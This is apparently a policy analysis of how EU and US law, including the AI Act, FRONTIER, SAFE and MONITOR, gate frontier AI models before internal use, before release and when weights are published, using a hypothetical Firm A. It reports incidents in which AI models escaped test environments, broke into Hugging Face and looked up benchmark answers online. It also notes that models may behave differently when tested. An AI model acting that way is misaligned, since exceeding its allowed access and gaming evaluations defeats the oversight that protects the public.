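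The Commission's first formal step was to send information requests in August. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission didn't name, as a step before any formal investigation. Soares reports that the questions covered protection against security threats, independent testing, and monitoring after release. The questions also covered copyright, and Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra ones about Article 55. The Commission separately pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

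On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this applies before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before they are released. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on models still in testing, because the Act is designed around products entering a market. The power to withdraw a model is limited here, since a company can't withdraw from Europe a model it has never supplied there. Another weakness, according to Harshvardhan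 Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, is that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved on to another.

According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required incident report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes code for the Ruby programming language. The incident happened before the Commission gained the power to issue fines in August, but the failure to report it may have continued after that.

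Resources may limit enforcement as much as the law does. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, about one for each company that received questions. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but the AI Office needs more money, expertise and political support. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 outside experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). That channel could be especially useful for unreleased models, which outsiders may not know exist.

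These powers don't create a licensing system, because Firm A can open the API in Europe without the Commission's approval. It must first complete its risk work and, if it has signed the code, submit its Model Report.

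## Federal review or approval before release: the US proposals of 2026

Like the EU, the United States has no law requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model. But since June 2026 the federal government has influenced when the public gets some new models, and several bills would give it legal powers to do so. The strongest bills would require companies to have a model tested or approved by the government or an auditor it has licensed. They differ on whether this must happen before release or before the company's own staff first use the model.

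### Voluntary review

An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government review of advanced models before release. The review happens only before a release, so it does not cover models that a company keeps in-house.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the government, which asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the models for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, concludes that this formalised a practice of government approval for public releases.

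The government's request delayed the public launch by only about two weeks, but a company that receives such a request doesn't know what standard it has to meet and has no obvious way to appeal. Members of Congress from both parties raised a similar complaint about a Commerce Department decision on export controls for frontier AI. In a June letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied.

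In September, six companies joined an accord with the administration. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that a White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline is a calendar date, so it applies whether or not a company is about to release anything. So an auditor could examine a model that only staff are using, if the company allows it.

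Critics object mainly to that last condition. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter to the Senate on 16 September. The coalition called voluntary commitments a step forward but said they reach only as far as companies allow. It asked for mandatory audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, also found the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies promising, but argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that only legislation could require them at every company.

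### The Great American AI Act and the states

The first detailed federal bill of the year was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in early June. It did not require federal review or approval before a model's release, and federal testing would have been voluntary. Large frontier developers would instead have had to retain independent verification organisations, federally licensed private bodies that would continuously assess whether a developer was controlling catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private organisations would be more agile than a federal regulator.

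The most disputed part was preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have regulated what happened after deployment, so whether a state could legislate would have depended on which act it chose as the trigger.

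That boundary is hard to apply to the laws the states have passed. A court could classify the transparency report under California's SB 53 as regulation of deployment, because it is due at deployment, or just as easily as regulation of development, because the law binds only developers and much of the report describes earlier risk work. Internal use is even harder to classify, because the model is in use before it is deployed, often to develop the next one. A state could also have tried to keep its law by rewriting the trigger so that anyone who sold access to a frontier model had to file the same report. It could then have argued that it was regulating sales.

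Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a critic saying the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but didn't think this focus justified preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

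### The FRONTIER Act's ordinary duties

*Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), seven weeks after the draft. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Most of the ordinary duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resemble California's. The bill adapts SB 53's definition of "deploy" and would require developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Unlike in California, they would need the government's agreement to follow a different schedule.

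The bill lets a developer postpone publishing its report when it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as the government gets the report by the time the first partner gets access. A developer could use this option for a restricted release like that of Claude Mythos Preview, to keep the report from potential attackers.

Unlike SB 53, FRONTIER defines a "substantial modification". The definition covers a significant change in how a model "is deployed", such as a new feature or a new way for customers to fine-tune it, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. This wording may be too narrow. If Firm A trained its model further and made it much better at hacking, but sold it through the same API on the same terms, it could argue that it hadn't changed how the model was deployed. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would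 write the detailed rules, would have 180 days to set criteria for substantial modifications and could try to close this gap.

The bill's incident reporting rules are stricter than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, and "loss of control" of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face under these rules, and perhaps the earlier escapes, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

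The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less compute.

### Emergency orders

FRONTIER doesn't require approval before any act. Firm A could train, use and sell its model unless the Secretary of Commerce ordered it to stop. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the Secretary could suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use after finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

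A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would last 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to federal court. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

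Suppose Firm A is in its second month of using the model internally when its verification organisation concludes that the model is about to cause a catastrophe. The organisation would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who could halt the internal use that week. California's Office of Emergency Services couldn't halt it, and the European Commission might first have to argue that the AI Act applied.

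The power depends on a demanding test, though. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's models first got out of their test environment in May, but that alone probably wouldn't have met the test. The Secretary would have needed evidence that the same behaviour could soon cause far greater harm. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, seems to have seen this gap. He sought new language on containing models after the break-in and wanted the House to take up the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

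The Secretary's power to restrict development may also start late. Like SB 53, the bill covers only a model that "was trained" past the threshold, so the Secretary might have nothing to restrict during the first half of Firm A's run.

Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The White House could still ask a company to delay a launch, but it could not order a delay on those grounds without the Secretary's finding and the right to a hearing. The clause would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. If Congress wanted both bills, it would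 have to decide which department was in charge.

### How FRONTIER's preemption changed

The July version of FRONTIER moved away from defining preemption by the act a state law regulated. It barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted. This version preserved general laws and state regulation of deployers and users.

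This avoids the argument over whether a report is about development or deployment, but it has odd results. California could not have made Firm A publish another report on its model, yet it could perhaps have required Firm A to seal its test networks, because containment is not one of the three areas. It might also have been able to regulate Firm B, the hosting company, as a deployer.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version doesn't preempt stronger state laws, and neither do the two rival bills, one from Schiff and one from a bipartisan group in the House. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The revised FRONTIER still relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.

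The change has weakened the bill's political support. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the July version and praised it for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Without preemption, Firm A would have to comply with the federal law and three state laws. Much of the paperwork would overlap, so a state legislature could reduce the burden by accepting the federal report in place of its own.

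### Bills that put the gate at release

A bill to create a federal AI Safety Board would require companies to give the board access to a model 45 days before its release. If Firm A's staff start using the model on 1 January and the API opens on 1 July, the board would get access on 17 May, four and a half months after the staff did. The board could find problems before customers encountered them, but a company that never planned to release its model would not have to give the board access.

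Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December as part of an AI safety package, according to a press release distributed by Targeted News Service, goes further. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a company would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensed private organisations would do the checking. Under FRONTIER, by contrast, a release goes ahead unless the Secretary can justify stopping it. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, and a statute would at least let companies read the rules in advance.

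Senators were also negotiating a different design in September. It would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a standard known as a duty of care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would have let the government block models and would have overridden state AI laws. A duty of care doesn't need a single trigger, because a court can ask whether a company behaved reasonably at any stage. But the company may not learn what counts as reasonable until after an accident.

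In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her views will matter more from January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

### The SAFE AI Act: testing before staff use the model

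Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as a set of minimum standards that states may exceed, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

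This is the proposal that would require government testing before internal use. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have made a claim under such a rule.

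The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit could apply even to a model never used outside the company.

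The idea has some support inside the industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to the statement. That bill would have CAISI track the extent to which AI systems do AI research on their own. The SAFE draft would go further and limit such research, but only in one country, whereas the signatories asked for an international effort.

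The table shows where each main proposal stood in early December. The House bills and Schiff's bill expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | What starts the main duty | Strongest federal power | What stays free | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order and September accord | The company's agreement | Asking a company to wait | Everything, legally | In operation |
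| Great American AI Act | Being a large frontier developer | Licensing verifiers | No act needs approval | Draft; its core became FRONTIER |
| FRONTIER Act | Deployment for the public report; internal use for confidential summaries | Emergency orders covering development, deployment and internal use | Every act, until an order | Introduced in July, since revised |
| AI Safety Board bill | A planned release, 45 days ahead | Access to the model | Training and internal use | Not passed |
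| MONITOR Act | Release | Refusing approval | Use without a release, as far as approval goes | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment | Blocking models and limiting pace | Training, within any pace limits | Discussion draft |

### What each gate prevents and delays

Federal review before release is meant to prevent harm by outsiders. If tests show that Firm A's model helps people make a biological weapon, the government can keep it from the public while the firm fixes the problem. This matters most if the firm plans to publish the weights. But the review doesn't prevent staff misuse, theft of the weights, or a model escaping its controls during the six months before the API opens.

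Requiring review or approval before internal use would cover those months, but not the testing that comes first. To measure how well a model could hack, government evaluators would have to run much the same test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If the test network failed to contain the model, the accident would happen before the review was complete, so the requirement would need a separate containment duty.

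The two gates cause different delays. Suppose a review takes 45 days. If the gate is at release, Firm A can submit its model in mid-May and open the API on 1 July as planned, because the review overlaps with internal use. If the gate is at internal use, staff have to wait until mid-February to use the model. If Firm A still wants six months of experience before selling it, the API opens in mid-August.

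A company that makes four major versions a year, each with its own 45-day review, would have a version waiting for 180 days of that year. Research could continue during the reviews, but staff would have to use the previous version. Evaluators already working inside the company, as the SAFE draft proposes, could shorten the wait by testing saved copies of the model before training ends.

### How a company could avoid each gate

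If the law required review or approval only before release, Firm A could sell the model's work instead of access to it. Its engineers could use the unreleased model to write software for 200 clients, who would receive the finished code without ever sending the model a request. If the law defined release as making the model available to a third party, Firm A would not have released it. This goes further than the ASP loophole, in which customers use the program remotely. It would suit a company that could make more money by using its model to do work for clients than by selling access to it.

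Congress could adopt the European Commission's test and count internal use as release when it is essential to a service for others, but it would have to decide which uses are essential. Firm A could also avoid the gate by releasing only a distilled model, unless the gate covered distilled models too.

If the gate were at internal use, firms would be tempted to classify that use as evaluation or training. Firm A could describe two months of programming by its new model as an evaluation of the model's programming ability. It could also give the model real tasks during reinforcement learning and keep the useful answers. Tying the gate to the model's access to important company systems would limit this, but it would not cover training on copies of real tasks in a sealed environment.

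Limits on pace are harder to avoid in these ways, because a cap on computing power applies whether a company calls the work research, testing or use. They are also harder to set, because CAISI would need to measure how quickly capabilities were growing, and tests of capability soon become outdated. A company subject to a limit could also move research abroad, or fall behind a foreign developer without one.

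### The case against mandatory gates

Opponents can argue that the government is too slow and too small to handle approval before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, warns that such a requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. With too few staff, CAISI would either approve models after a superficial look or delay them for months. The paper also notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from nothing. Staffing is therefore a solvable problem if Congress funds it, at least while the number of companies stays small. Private assessment would also take time to begin, since FRONTIER's largest developers would not have to retain a verification organisation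 until a year after the first one with spare capacity got its licence.

A harder objection is that requiring federal approval before release gives officials power over companies they may want to favour or punish. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff of the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to the White House, which raised questions about the centre's independence. If the centre could limit a company's research, a president could use it to punish a rival's donors or help an ally.

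Supporters of a gate can reply that the informal system already gives the White House much of this influence, without published criteria or a right to a hearing. FRONTIER's emergency orders show that a statute can add written reasons, expiry dates, reports to Congress and judicial review. But these protections suit an order to stop better than a refusal to approve, because a model stays off the market while the company appeals a refusal. An official can therefore cause most of the harm just by being slow. Automatic approval after a deadline would reduce that risk, but an understaffed agency might then let dangerous models through.

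Delay can also make people less safe. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who have to repair them, and withholding it from them for 45 days would give attackers with another model more time. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview suggests a partial solution: let selected defenders use a model while the review continues. The government would then have to decide who counts as a defender. Foreign competition is harder to address. A US law could require approval for foreign models sold in the United States, but it couldn't stop people elsewhere from using them or recall weights that a foreign company had published.

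Approval may also give false reassurance, since testers can miss dangerous abilities and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A company could then cite its licence in its defence after an accident. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore argues that the other obligations will matter only if companies face liability without a blanket exemption, but warns that turning this principle into a workable standard is the hardest part. The SAFE draft's liability rules are an attempt at such a standard.

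Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE draft's biggest problem is its timetable, because most of its measures would start only 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in March 2027, government testing before internal use would begin in September 2028. The secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately. Until testing began, the federal government would rely on these powers to stop a model after learning of a danger, and on whatever companies had agreed to show the government.

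## Publishing the weights

A government can order a developer to switch off an API, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Yet the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply much the same duties to both kinds of release.

A model behind an API has two kinds of safeguard. It has been trained to refuse some requests, and separate software on the developer's servers filters requests, keeps logs and blocks accounts. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get that software and can remove the refusals with further training, usually for a tiny fraction of the model's original cost. According to Forkast, a news site, people can quickly strip the safeguards from open-weight models and run copies on machines with no network connection. Its example was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's 1.4 terabytes of weights fit on an ordinary hard drive, although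 running it takes much more expensive equipment.

Supporters of open weights accept that publication is irreversible. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Supporters and critics disagree about how the law should respond.

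### What a developer can still do afterwards

Most of the duties that safety laws impose after release assume that the developer still controls the model.

| Duty | Model available only through an API | Weights available to download |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer can log every request | Only on the developer's own service |
| Cut off a dangerous user | Yes | No |
| Update the safeguards | Yes, for everyone at once | Only in a new version, which nobody has to install |
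| Withdraw the model | Yes | The developer can delete its own download page, but copies remain |
| Report incidents | Yes, from its own logs | Yes, if somebody tells the developer |
| Protect the weights from theft | Yes | Pointless |
| Keep documentation up to date | Yes | Yes |

Makers of ordinary software also lose control of the copies they release, but most users install security updates because the updates protect them. An update that makes a model refuse more requests protects other people, and anyone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old version. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July. In August the model drew scrutiny because it had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot could publish a better successor, but it couldn't replace the copies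 of K3 that people already had.

Incident response is only partly possible. Suppose a criminal uses Firm A's published model to break into a water company. Once Firm A hears about the break-in, it can inform the regulator, test whether its model could have carried out the attack, and warn other water companies. It can't identify the attacker from its logs or prevent a second attack with the same copy.

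The developer therefore has three duties to meet before publication. It must test what the model can do, including after someone has trained its refusals away, since an attacker would use that version. It must remove any dangerous ability it doesn't want to spread. And it must decide whether to publish at all, using criteria it set in advance. The assessment needs a wider safety margin than one for a model offered through an API, because better tools and more computing per request may make the model more capable later, when the developer can no longer restrict it. Documentation and incident reports can follow publication.

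### Europe's exemption for open models

The AI Act's only special rule for open models reduces their providers' duties. A provider that qualifies doesn't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either.

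The European Commission's guidelines set three conditions:

- The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require credit to the original developer, or require people to share modified versions on the same terms. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use fails, as does one that requires large users to buy a separate licence. Proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses are acceptable.
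- The provider can't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. Free academic use with paid commercial use counts as charging, and so does offering the model only on the provider's own website with advertising. Collecting users' personal data usually counts too. Optional paid support is fine if the model also works without it.
- The weights must be public, along with information on the model's architecture and how to use it.

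Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 seems to fail the first condition. Companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. Most people would still call K3 an open-weight model, so the legal category is narrower than the everyday one.

Firm A can't use the exemption under any licence, because it excludes systemic-risk models. The exemption mainly matters for models between about 10^23 operations, the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model, and 10^25. Suppose a company sells API access to such a model for twelve days and then publishes the weights on qualifying terms. It owes the technical documentation only for those twelve days. Ending a transparency duty at publication makes some sense, since anyone can then inspect the model, but ending a duty to prevent misuse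 would make none. The Act sensibly withholds the exemption from the models most likely to be dangerous, but it doesn't add a duty for publishing their weights.

### A second trigger after an API release

If Firm A publishes its model's weights a year after opening the API, the release triggers no new obligations in Europe because the model is already on the market there. California requires another transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, and publishing the weights doesn't modify the model.

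By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification. Firm A would therefore have to publish a second report, including any new assessment of catastrophic risk. Of the main laws and bills, this one most clearly treats publishing weights as a source of new risk even if the model hasn't changed.

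The provision has gaps, though. Releasing weights counts only if it "necessitates" a risk assessment, and Firm A could argue that its assessment before the API launch already covered publication. Firm A could also post the report at the same moment as the weights, leaving nobody time to respond. The bill requires a risk framework only from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller developer would still have to publish a report, but the report might contain no risk assessment. The bill also doesn't define "releasing", so it is unclear whether giving copies to 200 customers under contract would count, even though any of them could leak the weights.

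The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The order could come before publication if the government knew the developer planned to publish the weights, but the bill doesn't require the developer to give notice.

The effectiveness of the bill's emergency orders also depends on when they are issued. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. By default, it would also cover modified versions of the model. But it wouldn't bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights and was acting alone. An order issued after publication could therefore stop Firm A from using its own model while thousands of other people kept using it.

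A better version of this trigger would require the developer to notify the government and submit its assessment, say, 30 days before giving copies to anyone outside its control. The government would then have time to use its emergency powers while they could still work.

### The export rule of January 2025

US law has previously treated published and unpublished weights differently. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule mostly controlled exports of advanced chips, but it also covered exports of unpublished weights from models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt.

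Firm A might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but it could have published them worldwide without one. That is odd for a safety rule but fairly normal for an export control, which is meant to keep things from other countries and can't do so once they are public. The rule gave developers a reason to guard secret weights, but it didn't address the harm that publishing them could do.

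In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and promised a replacement. Published weights remained exempt, and the special licence requirement for unpublished weights never took practical effect. The department has since made at least one decision on export controls for frontier AI, and members of Congress questioned the standards used in that decision in June 2026.

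Attention has also shifted to weights from abroad, which an export rule can do little about. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported in July that the administration was debating how to respond to increasingly popular Chinese open-weight models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the company's next model on 23 October 2026, with immediate access through its apps and API, and promised the weights by 4 November. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on schedule, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day. In the twelve days between the two releases, Moonshot could still have changed the model or cancelled the release of the weights.

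Moonshot had already tried to make the model less dangerous. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot found the model's hacking ability grew as training continued, although nobody had set out to train it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

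Moonshot then measured the effect with a private test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had to turn the flaw into an attack that could run any code on the target. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts. The released model solved 81%, and the older K3 solved 33.3%. The removals reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

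This comparison is useful because developers rarely publish results with and without such a measure. But it tests the model as released, so it doesn't show how easily someone could restore the lost ability by training on similar security material. Maier also points out that outsiders can't check Moonshot's comparison with closed models, because the test is internal.

Existing laws would have required little or nothing new on 4 November. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with more training after the original run, so the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as one model. If K3 was already on the EU market, neither the October launch nor the November release was a new placing on the market, and any systemic-risk duties would have continued. California might have required a transparency report in October for a substantially modified model, but not another in November.

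Even that depends on K3.1 Pro's training compute, which Moonshot hasn't disclosed. The model uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to TechNode. By the usual formula, it would pass the EU threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens and the American one after about 160 trillion. It is therefore probably above the EU threshold but could well be below the American one, which would put it outside SB 53 and FRONTIER altogether.

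If a separate trigger for publishing weights had covered the model, Moonshot would have had three main tasks between the two dates. It would have had to test a copy after training away the refusals and trying to restore the hacking ability. It would also have had to give outside evaluators secure access to the weights so they could repeat those tests, and record why the results justified publication. API logs could have helped by showing what early users tried to do, but they would have missed any attacker patient enough to wait for the weights.

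Twelve days is probably too short for all of this, but it allows time for an outside check. CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint test of K3's hacking ability on 23 July, a week after its API launch and four days before the deadline for its weights. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. It never gained full control of the target when tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

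The institutes called their results preliminary and ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also had no power to delay the release. With a 30-day notice period starting at the API launch, Moonshot could not have published K3.1 Pro's weights until 22 November, 18 days later than it did.

### Whether publishing should carry heavier duties

The case for openness rests partly on competition. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, almost level with the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A company that can download a nearly equal model can switch to it if a closed provider raises its prices or cuts off access. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter argue that this independence also makes AI safer, because reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

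Publishing the weights also lets outsiders study a model without asking permission. Before 4 November, nobody outside Moonshot could run K3.1 Pro on their own machines, inspect its weights or look for ways to make it safer. Researchers studying closed models depend on access that the company can limit or withdraw.

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that keeping a model's weights private doesn't make it safe. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, argues that the incident counts against relying on closed models, since open weights weren't involved. But it doesn't show that publishing OpenAI's research model would have been safer, because OpenAI could stop its own evaluation but couldn't have stopped other people from running their copies.

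Supporters of heavier duties argue that dangerous abilities now reach published models quickly. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. According to The Decoder, the UK institute has since estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the institute's conclusion that defenders have only a short time to prepare before today's most advanced hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards.

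Some published models have few safeguards to remove. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that one DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking or online scams. Requiring developers to train models to refuse better would discourage casual misuse, but it wouldn't stop anyone able to retrain the model. For published weights, what the model can do without any refusals matters more than how well it refuses.

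Both sides have money at stake. Axios notes that chip makers such as Nvidia gain from every additional model, while Anthropic, the clearest industry sceptic, sells access to closed ones. But their positions are closer than the public argument suggests. The letter's signatories oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes a ban on open weights and wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He worries most about biology, where a model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence takes years. The signatories argue that defenders need equally capable models, but this argument is stronger for software, which people can often repair in days.

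The main disagreement is over what happens when a model fails the test. A developer can often fix an API model by adding filters, so failing may only delay its release. If an open-weight model has a dangerous ability that the developer can't remove, the only effective remedy is not to publish the weights, so mandatory testing amounts to a ban on that model.

A regulator would also need a baseline for comparison. Models people can already download make a better baseline than closed models, whose operators can block attackers. Moonshot instead justified its release partly by arguing that K3.1 Pro was worse at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test, so by that measure K3.1 Pro added little to what people could already download. But if every developer may match the last release and go slightly further,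 a series of small steps could end in a model that no regulator would have approved all at once. A fixed limit on the most dangerous abilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, would prevent that.

Foreign developers are the main weakness of any such rule. A US notice requirement could bind Firm A, but it couldn't prevent Moonshot from publishing weights in China. An emergency order might require Hugging Face, an American company, to remove the file, but a mirror abroad could still offer it. If only American and European developers had to wait, some of their users would switch to Chinese models that nobody had tested in the same way. This is a reason to keep the waiting period short and limit it to the most capable models. It is a weaker reason to have no trigger while the most capable models are still American and closed, because publishing one of those would give attackers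 far more than another Moonshot model would.

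## Hosting models made by others

American and European regulators have little power over Moonshot AI in China, but they can fine a company in Virginia or Dublin that stores or runs Moonshot's models. The main safety laws nevertheless place almost no duties on hosts.

### What different hosts can see and stop

A repository, such as Hugging Face, stores weights for people to download. An inference host, such as Firm B, runs published weights on its own machines and sells access to them. A cloud firm rents out machines, and its customers install whatever they like. Some companies do all three. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) puts Google's catalogue of hosted models at over 130 and Microsoft's at over 1,700. Both companies also rent out bare machines. A law should therefore attach duties to the activity rather than to a type of company.

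| Host | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The files, the uploader's account and the number of downloads | New downloads from its own site |
| Inference host | Customers' requests and the model's answers | Any request, any customer or the whole service |
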